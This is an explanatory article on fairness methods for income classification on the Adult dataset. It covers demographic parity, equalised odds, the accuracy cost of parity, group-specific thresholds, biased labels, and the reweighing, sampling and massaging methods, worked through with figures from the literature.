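# Fair classification on income data: how reweighting, constraints and threshold adjustment trade accuracy against demographic parity

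## What does it mean for an income classifier to treat men and women equally?

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that studies differences in how classifiers sort different groups of people. A classifier is a program that sorts people into classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Researchers define measures of unequal treatment and build methods to reduce it. They have tested a large share of those methods on the same task, predicting from survey answers whether an American adult earned more than $50,000 a year.

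The answers come from a dataset called Adult. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person, with 14 attributes such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours, and a label for whether the person's income exceeded $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used them. Many researchers drop the rows with missing values, which leaves 45,222 people.

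Predicting the label is a binary classification problem because there are two possible answers. A learning algorithm uses a training set, a list of people with both attributes and labels, to find a rule that predicts the labels from the attributes. Researchers then apply the rule to a test set of people whose labels the algorithm was not given. Accuracy is the share of people in the test set whose labels the rule predicts correctly.

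Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a person is to be in the positive class (here, the high earners), then compare it with a threshold to make a decision. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each attribute by a learned weight, adds the products to get a total t, and converts t into the score 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A total of 0.4 gives a score of about 0.60. The classifier labels that person a high earner if the threshold is the usual 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

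*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) gives the counts by sex and income for the 45,222 people. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| | $50,000 or less | Above $50,000 | Total | Share above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,988 | 9,539 | 30,527 | 31.2% |
| Women | 13,026 | 1,669 | 14,695 | 11.4% |
| All | 34,014 | 11,208 | 45,222 | 24.8% |

The shares in the last column are the base rates. The women's rate is 36% of the men's, a difference of 19.9 percentage points. This difference is in the labels before anyone trains a classifier. The $50,000 income cutoff was also high for 1994. According to Ding and colleagues, it was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States that year, and the 89th percentile among women.

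### Measures of equal treatment

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same positive rate, which is the share of the group that the classifier predicts to be high earners. For men and women, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man), where Ŷ = 1 is a prediction of high income. This condition does not depend on the true labels.

Real classifiers rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers measure the parity gap, which is the difference between the two positive rates. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) give the example of an employer who accepts four out of five male applicants and two out of five female applicants. The rates are 80% and 40%, so the gap is 40 percentage points. They chose the difference because statistical tests of whether two hiring rates differ start from the same quantity, but they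 concede that similar arguments support using a ratio.

The ratio version is the p%-rule, which requires the lower positive rate to be at least p% of the higher one. In the example, 40/80 is 50%, so the employer satisfies the 50%-rule but no stricter one. The usual choice is p = 80, the four-fifths rule, which has been in US federal guidelines on employee selection since August 1978. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies following the guidelines generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The commission now plans to rescind the guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026.

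The original four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A difference in selection rates below the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers, such as ten applicants. Zafar and colleagues turned the rule into an exact inequality and dropped the exceptions.

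Both the gap and the ratio depend only on the decisions, not on whether they are correct. Equal opportunity takes correctness into account by requiring that people who truly belong to the positive class have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group. Equalised odds adds the requirement that people who truly belong to the negative class have the same chance of a wrong positive prediction in every group.

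Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, which is close to the proportions in Adult. If a classifier correctly labels 18 of the high-earning men and 6 of the high-earning women, it identifies 60% of high earners in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. If it also wrongly labels 7 of the 70 low-earning men and 9 of the 90 low-earning women as high earners, the error rate is 10% for low earners in both groups, so equalised odds holds too. But the classifier then predicts high earnings for 25 men and only 15 women. The parity gap is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 60%, well below four-fifths.

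More generally, if a classifier accepts a share t of the true high earners in each group and wrongly accepts a share f of the low earners, a group with base rate b has a positive rate of b·t + (1 − b)·f. The parity gap between two groups is therefore the difference in their base rates times (t − f). In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 points. When base rates differ, the gap is zero only if t equals f, which means the classifier accepts high and low earners at the same rate within each group and its predictions don't help distinguish them.

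A useful classifier for Adult cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, so someone has to choose between them. Zafar and colleagues base the choice on how far one trusts the labels. If the labels come from decisions biased against a group, requiring equal positive rates is a way to avoid repeating the bias. If the labels are right, unequal positive rates may reflect real differences between the groups, and a measure based on errors is more suitable.

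Adult fits neither description well. Its label records what a person earned, not an employer's judgment of them, but the pay itself may have been unfair. Kamiran and Calders cite US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that put women's pay at 62% of men's in 1970 and 80% in 2004, and they treat such records as the product of a biased process. But the raw ratio also reflects differences in hours and occupation, so it doesn't show how much of the 19.9-point gap in Adult is unfair.

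### A classifier trained for accuracy alone

In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on Adult for accuracy alone and averaged the results of ten runs with different data splits. Accuracy was 85.35%. The parity gap between men and women was 16.67 points, and the ratio of their positive rates was 32.5%. The share of high earners correctly classified as such differed by 7.93 points between men and women. The equalised-odds figure, which also counts false positives, was 14.16.

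A gap of 16.67 points and a ratio of 32.5% imply that the network predicted high income for roughly 25% of men and 8% of women, both below the base rates of 31.2% and 11.4%. The gap is therefore smaller than in the labels, down from 19.9 points to 16.7, but the ratio is worse, down from 36% to 32.5%. The worsening is not large, given that the ratio varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The equal-opportunity gap is even less certain, at 7.93 with a standard deviation of 2.88, and Adult has only 1,669 high-earning women on whom to measure it.

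An accuracy of 85.35% is only about 10 percentage points better than that of a classifier that predicts low income for everyone, which is right about 34,014 of the 45,222 people, or 75.2%. This trivial classifier has no parity gap, since both groups' positive rates are zero. It also satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero for both groups. The p%-rule is undefined here, as the ratio is zero divided by zero. A useless classifier can therefore do as well on a fairness measure as a good one, so researchers always report fairness alongside accuracy or a similar measure.

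The network is about 10 points more accurate than the constant answer, which scores 75.2%. A method that loses 2 points of accuracy to close the gap between men and women therefore loses a fifth of that advantage.

### Deleting the sex column

Removing sex from the data did not narrow the parity gap when Kamiran and Calders tried it on the full 48,842 rows. They used a decision tree, which puts each person through a sequence of tests on the attributes. The tree's gap was 16.48 points with the sex column and 16.65 points without it. The labels themselves have a gap of 19.45 points.

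The remaining columns contain much of the same information. Adult includes each person's relationship to the household, and for people listed as husband or wife, this gives the same information as the sex column. Occupation, marital status and weekly hours can provide weaker clues. The gap can also persist without the tree inferring anyone's sex, because training for accuracy favours attributes associated with high income. If those attributes are more common among men, more men receive a positive prediction.

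Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, and its strength varied across the datasets they tried. In German credit data, deleting the sensitive attribute (the trait that defines the groups being compared) lowered the gap from 11.09 to 9.32 points. In data on crime in US communities, with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 40.14 to 38.07. In the 2001 Dutch census, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious occupation, the gap between men and women fell by almost half, from 34.91 to 17.92. Deletion can help if the other columns predict the deleted attribute poorly, but in Adult they predict sex well. Also deleting the columns that correlate most with sex typically lowered accuracy along with the gap in their tests.

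The neural network of Han and colleagues also took only non-sensitive attributes as inputs, and its gap was still 16.67 points. A classifier that does not use a person's sex when making a decision about them is called attribute-blind, and one that does is called attribute-aware. This distinction matters legally, but it concerns only the moment of decision. An attribute-blind classifier may still have been trained using everyone's sex to measure and correct the gap. Kamiran and Calders designed their method to work this way, as did Zafar and colleagues.

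### Where the methods intervene, and how to compare them

Methods that act on the gap directly fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving high-earning women more weight, before a standard algorithm learns from it. In-processing changes the training algorithm so that it maximizes accuracy subject to a limit on some measure of unfairness, or with a penalty for it. Post-processing changes the decisions of a finished classifier, for instance by setting a lower threshold for women than for men. These methods require different kinds of access. For example, someone who has only the scores from a vendor's classifier cannot change the training data, but can still adjust the thresholds if they know each person's sex.

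Methods are compared on both accuracy and parity gap, so there is often no single best one. Suppose one method reaches 84% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, and another reaches 82% with a gap of 1 point. Which is better depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a point of parity. But a method with 83% accuracy and a gap of 8 points can be ruled out, because the 84% method is better on both measures. The results that remain after ruling out all such cases form the Pareto frontier. For any result on the frontier, every tested alternative that is better on one measure is worse on the other.

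Kamiran and Calders defined the same idea formally and called it "DA-optimal", for discrimination and accuracy. One classifier strictly dominates another if it is at least as accurate, has a gap at most as large, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. They kept the sign of the gap (men's rate minus women's), so a classifier that favours women can also be optimal, as long as no classifier with an equally low gap is more accurate. A frontier depends on which classifiers are compared. If the only candidates on Adult were the neural network and the constant answer "low income", both would be on it. Adding a classifier with no gap and an accuracy above 75.2% would remove the constant answer from the frontier.

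## Why does equalising positive rates cost accuracy, and how much must it cost?

A classifier that made no mistakes on Adult would reproduce the base rates, 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, and so have a parity gap of 19.9 points. Equalising the positive rates would require misclassifying some people, so demographic parity rules out perfect accuracy whenever base rates differ. The loss in accuracy depends on the size of each group and, for a real classifier, on how uncertain the changed predictions originally were.

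### The least a perfect classifier can lose

Kamiran and Calders calculated the least accuracy a perfect classifier must lose to equalise positive rates. Such a classifier can narrow the gap between men's and women's rates only by wrongly predicting high income for low-earning women or low income for high-earning men. Each error lowers accuracy by 1/45,222, but an extra positive prediction for a woman raises the women's rate by 1/14,695, while one fewer for a man lowers the men's rate by only 1/30,527. Changing a woman's prediction therefore closes about twice as much of the gap, so changing only women's predictions loses the least accuracy.

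Full parity then requires 2,923 low-earning women (19.9% of all women) to switch from a low prediction to a high one. The women's positive rate rises to 31.2%, the same as the men's, and accuracy falls by 2,923/45,222, or 6.5 points. In general:

accuracy lost = (smaller group's share of the data) × (gap removed)

For Adult this is 0.325 × 19.9.

This method raises the overall positive rate from 24.8% to 31.2%, which is no use to a bank with a fixed number of loans to give. If the overall rate has to stay the same, every woman who gains a positive prediction needs a man who loses one. Each such pair adds two errors and closes the gap by 1/14,695 + 1/30,527. Adult needs 1,973 pairs, after which both groups have a positive rate of 24.8%. The general formula is:

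accuracy lost = 2 × (women's share) × (men's share) × (gap removed)

For Adult, that gives 2 × 0.325 × 0.675 × 19.9, or 8.7 points. Both losses are linear in the amount of the gap closed, so closing half the gap reduces accuracy by half as much.

The accuracy loss also depends on each group's share of the dataset. Women make up a third of Adult. If they made up half and the base rates stayed the same, both formulas would give a loss of 9.9 points.

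Overall accuracy can hide a large loss for the smaller group. With the method that loses the least accuracy, all 2,923 errors fall on women, whose error rate rises from zero to 19.9%, while men's stays at zero. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, therefore added the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. They proved that under demographic parity this sum is at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

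If a classifier predicts high income for a share r of a group and the true share is b, it must be wrong about at least |b − r| of the group, because even the best assignment of predictions to people leaves that share mismatched. Under parity, r is the same for men and women, whose true shares are 0.312 and 0.114. The two error rates therefore sum to at least |0.312 − r| + |0.114 − r|, which is never below 0.199, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.9% or more. If a parity gap remains, the bound on the sum falls by the size of that gap.

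The bound holds for every algorithm and every way of processing the attributes. It also yields Kamiran and Calders's first formula. Overall error is a weighted average of the two groups' error rates, so it is at least the smaller weight times the sum of those rates. Under exact parity that sum is at least 19.9 points, so overall error is again at least 0.325 × 19.9 = 6.5 points, and no classifier with exact parity can be more than 93.5% accurate on Adult.

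Real classifiers fall well short of this limit. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult without any fairness method, and its two error rates already summed to 27.5 points, well above the minimum that parity requires. The bound would matter more if someone could predict income almost perfectly. For a classifier with 85% accuracy, the bound can't be used to estimate how many errors parity would add.

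### Changing an imperfect classifier's decisions at random

Changing an imperfect classifier's decisions can correct some errors as well as introduce new ones. Suppose we flip 100 random decisions by a classifier that is 85.35% accurate, like the baseline network of Han and colleagues. On average, 85.35 correct decisions become wrong and 14.65 wrong ones become correct, for a net loss of 70.7 correct decisions, compared with 100 for a perfect classifier.

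Kamiran and Calders's second theorem makes this adjustment. It multiplies both formulas by (2 × accuracy − 1), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss. For the baseline, with its gap of 16.67 points, the expected losses are:

- 0.707 × 0.325 × 16.67 = 3.8 points if the overall positive rate may change
- 0.707 × 2 × 0.325 × 0.675 × 16.67 = 5.2 points if it may not

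Accuracy would drop to about 81.5% or 80.2%. That is a large part of the network's 10-point advantage over predicting low income for everyone.

The theorem assumes that the flipped decisions are right as often as decisions in general. It gives the average loss over all datasets on which the classifier has the same accuracy and gap, and the loss on Adult is larger than that average. In the version that loses less accuracy, all the flipped decisions are for women predicted to be low earners, who make up about 92% of women. Since only 11.4% of women are high earners, at least 88% of those predictions must be right. Using 88% instead of the overall accuracy of 85.35% gives a loss of at least 4.1 points, rather than 3.8.

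### Why scores make parity cheaper

Random flipping selects low predictions without regard to their scores, but the expected loss of accuracy depends on the score. Consider two women with scores of 0.48 and 0.02, who both get a low prediction at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the scores are accurate, the first woman's low prediction has a 52% chance of being right, and changing it to high reduces that chance to 48%. The expected loss is 0.04 of a correct prediction. For the second woman, it is 0.96. In general, changing a low prediction with score s reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 1 − 2s.

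It therefore makes sense to start with the women just below the threshold and work downwards. The first changes barely reduce accuracy, and each further change reduces it by slightly more than the last. Kamiran and Calders plotted the resulting curve on Adult, without deriving it, for three kinds of classifier: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and naive Bayes (which multiplies together the evidence from each attribute). In all three cases, the classifiers that used scores did considerably better than the straight line from random flipping.

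Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of the parity required, so closing each further point of the gap loses at least as much accuracy as closing the one before. This is because any two classifiers on the frontier can be mixed by tossing a coin for each person to decide which one to use. The mixture has the average accuracy of the two and a gap no larger than their average. The frontier must be at least as good as every such mixture, so its accuracy can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points. Halving the gap therefore loses at most half the accuracy that closing it completely would.

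### The most accurate rule for a given gap

If we start with borderline cases, we still have to decide how many changes to make among women and how many among men. A Lagrangian, the standard tool for maximising one quantity while limiting another, determines this split.

Let s be a person's score, calculated from attributes that include sex, and assume it is accurate, so that a high prediction is right with probability s and a low one with probability 1 − s. Choosing high over low then changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2s − 1. Let m and w be the shares of men and women in the data. The gap, men's rate of high predictions minus women's, is the average over everyone of a value that is 1/m for a man predicted high, −1/w for a woman predicted high, and 0 for anyone predicted low.

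Now put a price λ on the gap and maximise accuracy − λ × gap. Each high prediction then contributes:

- 2s − 1 − λ/m for a man
- 2s − 1 + λ/w for a woman

Nobody's contribution depends on anyone else's prediction, so the best rule is to predict high income exactly when the contribution is positive:

- for a man, when s > 1/2 + λ/(2m)
- for a woman, when s > 1/2 − λ/(2w)

At λ = 0 both thresholds are 1/2, which maximises accuracy without regard to the gap in positive rates. Raising λ moves the thresholds apart and narrows the gap, so the right λ is the smallest that brings the gap down to the permitted level.

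Each shift is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so in Adult the women's threshold moves 2.08 times as far as the men's. With λ = 0.13, the thresholds are about 0.60 for men and 0.30 for women. Changing the prediction for a woman at her threshold loses 0.40 of a correct prediction on average, compared with 0.19 for a man at his, but it also closes 2.08 times as much of the gap. The accuracy lost per point of gap closed is therefore the same for both groups. If it weren't, one could save accuracy by changing more predictions in the group that loses less per point and fewer in the other.

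That common rate is λ, the accuracy lost per point of the gap closed. At λ = 0.13, closing one more point lowers accuracy by 0.13 points. Raising λ above 0.325 achieves nothing more, because at 0.325 the women's threshold reaches zero and every woman gets a positive prediction. A perfect classifier also loses 0.325 points of accuracy per point of the gap closed, because every prediction it changes was certainly right. Randomly flipping the baseline's predictions loses about 0.23 points of accuracy per point of the gap from the start.

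Several groups of researchers reached this rule in different ways. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved without a Lagrangian that group-specific thresholds are optimal for courts deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Whatever share of each group a court detains, it prevents as much violent crime as possible by detaining the riskiest people in that group, which means setting a risk threshold for the group. Menon and Williamson derived the thresholds for a fixed trade-off parameter λ. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) then expressed them in terms of the gap that the user will tolerate.

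The rule is attribute-aware, since it needs a person's sex to choose the threshold. Menon and Williamson also solved the attribute-blind case, in which the threshold depends on q, the probability that the person is a woman given their other attributes. The threshold is then 1/2 + (λ/2) × [(1 − q)/m − q/w], and the score s is calculated without sex. Someone listed as a wife in Adult has a q of almost 1 and so gets almost the same shift as under the attribute-aware rule. If the other attributes reveal nothing about sex, q is 0.325 and the threshold stays at 1/2. The blind rule can't do better than the aware one, because it has less information. Kamiran and Calders therefore treated their attribute-aware results as a ceiling for the attribute-blind methods they later built.

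Parity can reduce accuracy even when groups have equal base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but a different spread of scores. A single threshold still detained more people from the group with more high scores. They also estimated the effect of parity using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Detaining the riskiest 30% overall meant detaining 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalising the two rates while still detaining 30% overall led to an estimated 9% increase in violent crime by the people released.

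Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult suggests how little accuracy can be lost in narrowing the gap in positive rates. They trained a second network to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. With a moderate penalty, the gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points and the error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, closing that much of the gap with random flips would have raised the error rate by about 3.5 points instead of 0.9.

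A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points, to 2.8, and raised the error rate by 3.5 points, to 20.1%. Changing the predictions of 0.4% of women would have achieved the same reduction and lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so the rest of the loss came from the training method. Measured trade-offs on Adult always include both the accuracy loss that parity requires and the loss that an inefficient method adds.

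### Is the loss real if the labels are biased?

All of these calculations count a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded label. Suppose the labels are past hiring decisions in which employers turned down many qualified women. A classifier that learned to do the same would score well against those labels, and a fairer one would lose measured accuracy each time it accepted a qualified woman whom an employer had rejected.

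Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), tested this argument by simulation, because real datasets rarely include a second, unbiased set of labels. They started from COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants from Florida, and generated unbiased labels that were statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. They then corrupted some labels to disadvantage one group, and trained classifiers that enforced parity to different degrees. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels, but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

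The simulation assumes equal base rates in the unbiased labels, so a classifier with unequal positive rates must misclassify some members of at least one group. But equal positive rates don't guarantee accuracy, as Wick and colleagues point out, since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity. They also say that the older results on the trade-off are sound. If the groups' true base rates differ, enforcing parity can reduce accuracy, and their own conclusion doesn't apply.

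Some evidence doesn't rely on simulated labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes a dataset on school performance with both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. After training on the biased labels, the methods showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but the trade-off was reversed on unbiased ones. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one dataset, chosen because its ordinary labels are known to be biased.

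Related theoretical work makes similar assumptions. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the dataset as given. The proof does not show whether any of these distributions describes the real population, which is a factual question.

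Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a fairness constraint would lead a learner back to the best classifier. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, which makes the true base rates equal. The training data is biased because either some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples are missing or some are labelled negative.

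Missing data can lead a learner to reject an entire group. Suppose the best rule accepts 9 of the 18 people in the disadvantaged group, and that 6 of the people it accepts and 3 of the people it rejects are truly positive. If two-thirds of the positives go missing at random, only 2 positives and 3 negatives remain among the accepted people. Negatives now outnumber positives even there, so a learner that maximises accuracy does best by rejecting everyone in the group.

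Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal opportunity on the biased data recovers the best rule, as long as the labels aren't too noisy and the advantaged group is large enough. In the example, the best rule accepts two thirds of the positives both before the loss (6 of 9) and after it (2 of 3), so it still satisfies equal opportunity. Demographic parity is less reliable. The best rule now accepts 5 of the 12 remaining people, or 42% instead of 50%, so it appears to violate parity on the biased data and the constraint excludes it. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the equal-opportunity result to arbitrary data distributions, but still required the most accurate classifier to be fair on the true data.

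The kind of bias also affects which measurements are reliable. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined the experiments of Wick and colleagues, notes that wrong labels don't change who is in the data or their attributes. Biased labels therefore cast doubt on a classifier's measured accuracy but don't affect its measured parity gap. If people are missing from the data, the measured gap can be wrong too.

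Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, put the objection in causal terms. They imagine a fair world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other attributes. In that world, base rates are equal and parity doesn't conflict with accuracy. To approximate it, they transform real data to remove the attribute's estimated effects. On US mortgage records, fairness then came with little or no loss of predictive performance. This result is a good test of whether the transformation worked, but it can't confirm the premise that differences in base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and how the data were collected.

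Adult fits this premise only in part, because its label is reported income rather than someone's decision. For women's true base rate to equal the men's 31.2%, the dataset would have to contain 4,592 high-earning women. It records 1,669, so the survey would have to have misclassified 64% of the high-earning women. Reporting errors on that scale aren't plausible, so if the task is to predict what people earned, most of the difference in base rates must be real.

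Predicting what people would have earned without discrimination is still a reasonable goal, but nobody has those labels. Estimating them requires a causal model of how sex affects education, occupation, hours and wages, and the measured loss of accuracy from enforcing parity would depend on that model. Kamiran and Calders saw this difficulty and measured accuracy against the recorded labels, even where a biased process might have produced them. They argued that any alternative would require assumptions about who had the wrong label, and would favour methods built on the same assumptions.

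The right measure of accuracy therefore depends on how the predictions are used. A lender who wants to know whether applicants can afford a repayment needs their actual income, however unfair the wages behind it, so losing accuracy makes the predictions less useful to that lender. An employer who used the same predictions to set salaries would perpetuate past pay differences, so agreement with the 1994 labels would be a poor measure of success.

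## How does reweighting the training data work, and what did it achieve on Adult?

A standard learning algorithm gives every person in the training data the same weight, so on Adult it links high income with being a man or with attributes that are common among men. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing method gives people different weights so that sex and income are no longer associated in the training data. It doesn't change anyone's attributes or label, and any algorithm that accepts weights can learn from the reweighted data.

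### Calculating the weights

A person's weight depends only on their sex and label:

weight = (number of people with that sex and label if the two were independent) / (number observed)

If sex and income were independent, the share of high earners among women would be the same as in the whole dataset, 24.8%, or 3,642 of the 14,695 women. Adult has only 1,669 high-earning women, so each gets a weight of 3,642/1,669, or 2.18. The same calculation gives the weights for the other three combinations of sex and income.

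| | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women above $50,000 | 1,669 | 3,642 | 2.18 |
| Women at $50,000 or less | 13,026 | 11,053 | 0.85 |
| Men above $50,000 | 9,539 | 7,566 | 0.79 |
| Men at $50,000 or less | 20,988 | 22,961 | 1.09 |

In the weighted data, high earners make up 3,642 of 14,695 women and 7,566 of 30,527 men. Both shares are 24.8%, so the gap in the training labels is zero. The weights do not change the total for each sex or the overall share of high earners.

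Algorithms use the weights in different ways. Logistic regression minimises a total penalty, and each person adds more to it the further their score is from their label. Reweighing multiplies each person's contribution by their weight, so a mistake about a high-earning woman adds 2.75 times as much as the same mistake about a high-earning man. A decision tree uses weighted counts instead of plain ones to choose its tests and label each branch. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, implements reweighing as a step that returns the same dataset with new weights.

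Other algorithms have no obvious way to use weights. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) gives the example of nearest neighbours, which classifies a person by a majority vote among the most similar people in the training data. Kamiran and Calders proposed sampling for such cases.

### Sampling and massaging

Uniform sampling builds a new training set in which each combination of sex and label has its expected size. For Adult, it draws 3,642 rows at random from the 1,669 high-earning women, so many of them appear more than once. It draws only 11,053 from the 13,026 low-earning women. On average this has the same effect as reweighing, but the random draws add some noise.

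Preferential sampling aims for the same four sizes but doesn't select rows at random. It first trains a ranker, which is an ordinary classifier whose only job is to score everyone in the training data. It then changes the rows closest to the boundary between the classes:

- It removes the 1,973 low-earning women with the highest scores and the 1,973 high-earning men with the lowest.
- It adds a second copy of the 1,973 low-earning men with the highest scores.
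- It includes every high-earning woman twice, and the 304 with the lowest scores a third time.

Kamiran and Calders made this choice because discrimination is most likely to have decided the borderline cases. Removing the highest-scoring low-earning women also leaves mostly high earners among the women near the boundary, so a classifier trained on the new data will tend to predict high income there.

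Massaging changes labels instead of rows. It also uses a ranker, and relabels the highest-scoring low-earning women as high earners and an equal number of the lowest-scoring high-earning men as low earners. The number of pairs is:

pairs = (gap in the labels) × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number of people)

For the employer who accepted four of five men and two of five women, the formula gives 0.4 × 5 × 5/10 = 1 pair. Massaging relabels the highest-scoring rejected woman as accepted and the lowest-scoring accepted man as rejected, which leaves three acceptances in each group.

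For Adult the formula gives slightly more than 1,973, which Kamiran and Calders's method rounds up to 1,974 pairs. The calculation is the same as for a perfect classifier that must keep its overall positive rate, except that massaging changes the training labels. It makes the fewest label changes that remove the gap without changing the overall share of high earners, but it still falsifies 3,948 labels, or 8.7% of the dataset. Kamiran and Calders described massaging as rather intrusive.

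| Method | What it changes | Needs a ranker? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | The weight of each row | No |
| Uniform sampling | How often rows appear, at random | No |
| Preferential sampling | How often borderline rows appear | Yes |
| Massaging | The labels of borderline rows | Yes |

### The original test on Adult

Kamiran and Calders tested all four methods on the full 48,842 rows. They combined each method with a decision tree, naive Bayes, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1, 3 and 7 neighbours, all with the default settings of the machine-learning package Weka. They ran massaging with two rankers, so there were 25 combinations of pre-processing and classifier.

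They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They pre-processed only the training parts and left the test part's rows and labels unchanged, so the results show how a classifier trained on balanced data performs on the unbalanced population.

On Adult, preferential sampling cut the demographic parity gap of a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier from 17.93 percentage points to 0.11. The classifier did not use the sensitive attribute as an input. Kamiran and Calders called the loss of accuracy modest.

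With the decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. These figures come from a second set of runs, in which the classifiers could use sex at prediction, but Kamiran and Calders found very similar results in both sets. By their formula, closing the gap that much with random flips would have lowered accuracy by at least 3.1 points. Predicting low income for everyone is right for 76.1% of these rows, so the 1.75-point loss is still more than a sixth of the tree's advantage over that baseline.

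Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best trade-offs overall. Both use scores to concentrate their changes on borderline cases, where a changed prediction loses the least accuracy. Reweighing kept accuracy high but removed less of the gap than massaging, and uniform sampling also gave worse trade-offs. Almost all the combinations did better than deleting the sex column and the columns most correlated with it.

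### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

Reweighing makes sex and income independent in the training data, but it doesn't make sex independent of the other attributes. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and a classifier's only input is whether someone works long hours. Fifty of the men and ten of the women do. Regardless of sex, 60% of people who work long hours are high earners, compared with 10% of everyone else. The base rates are therefore 35% for men and 15% for women. A classifier trained for accuracy predicts high income for everyone who works long hours and no one else, so its positive rates are 50% for men and 10% for women.

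Reweighing brings both base rates to 25%. Most high earners who work long hours are men, and reweighing lowers their weights, so the weighted share of high earners among people who work long hours drops from 60% to 54%. That is still a majority, so the classifier makes the same predictions as before. Its predictions still have a gap of 40 points, even though the weighted training labels have none.

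Giving the classifier access to sex doesn't guarantee parity either. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a logistic regression includes the sensitive attribute and has the right form and enough data, reweighing adds the same constant to the total t of everyone in a group. The constant is the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's base rate, where the log-odds of a share b is ln(b/(1 − b)).

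For Adult, the constants are +0.94 for women and −0.32 for men. Adding 0.94 to t has the same effect as lowering the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.28, and subtracting 0.32 has the same effect as raising the men's threshold from 0.5 to 0.58. Reweighing therefore changes predictions only for women whose original scores were between 0.28 and 0.5, and for men whose original scores were between 0.5 and 0.58.

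These thresholds are close to an efficient pair, since the most accurate rule would set the men's threshold at 0.61 if the women's were 0.28. But they depend only on the base rates, not on how many people have scores in the affected ranges, so the positive rates may still differ. For example, if the attributes determined income completely, every score would be 0 or 1, so reweighing would change no predictions and the gap would stay at 19.9 points.

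Without the sex column, a classifier can make this adjustment only to the extent that other attributes reveal a person's sex. For people whose attributes are about equally common among men and women, the higher weights of high-earning women and the lower weights of high-earning men partly cancel out.

The learner also affects how much the weights matter. A weight determines how much an error adds to the total penalty, so it has most influence when errors are unavoidable and reducing some means accepting others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect deep neural networks early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Limiting the size of the network's parameters restored some of the effect, but they saw no principled way to choose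 a limit that would produce the intended effect.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical account of how the weights' effect fades. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) adds that the fading depends on the penalty used in training. With the usual penalties, which shrink exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident, a simple linear classifier ends up with the widest-margin boundary between the classes, whatever the weights. If the penalty shrinks more slowly, the weights continue to affect the boundary. On Adult, a network can reach the stage where the weights stop mattering only by memorising people whose incomes don't fit their attributes, so the problem mainly concerns large networks trained for a long time.

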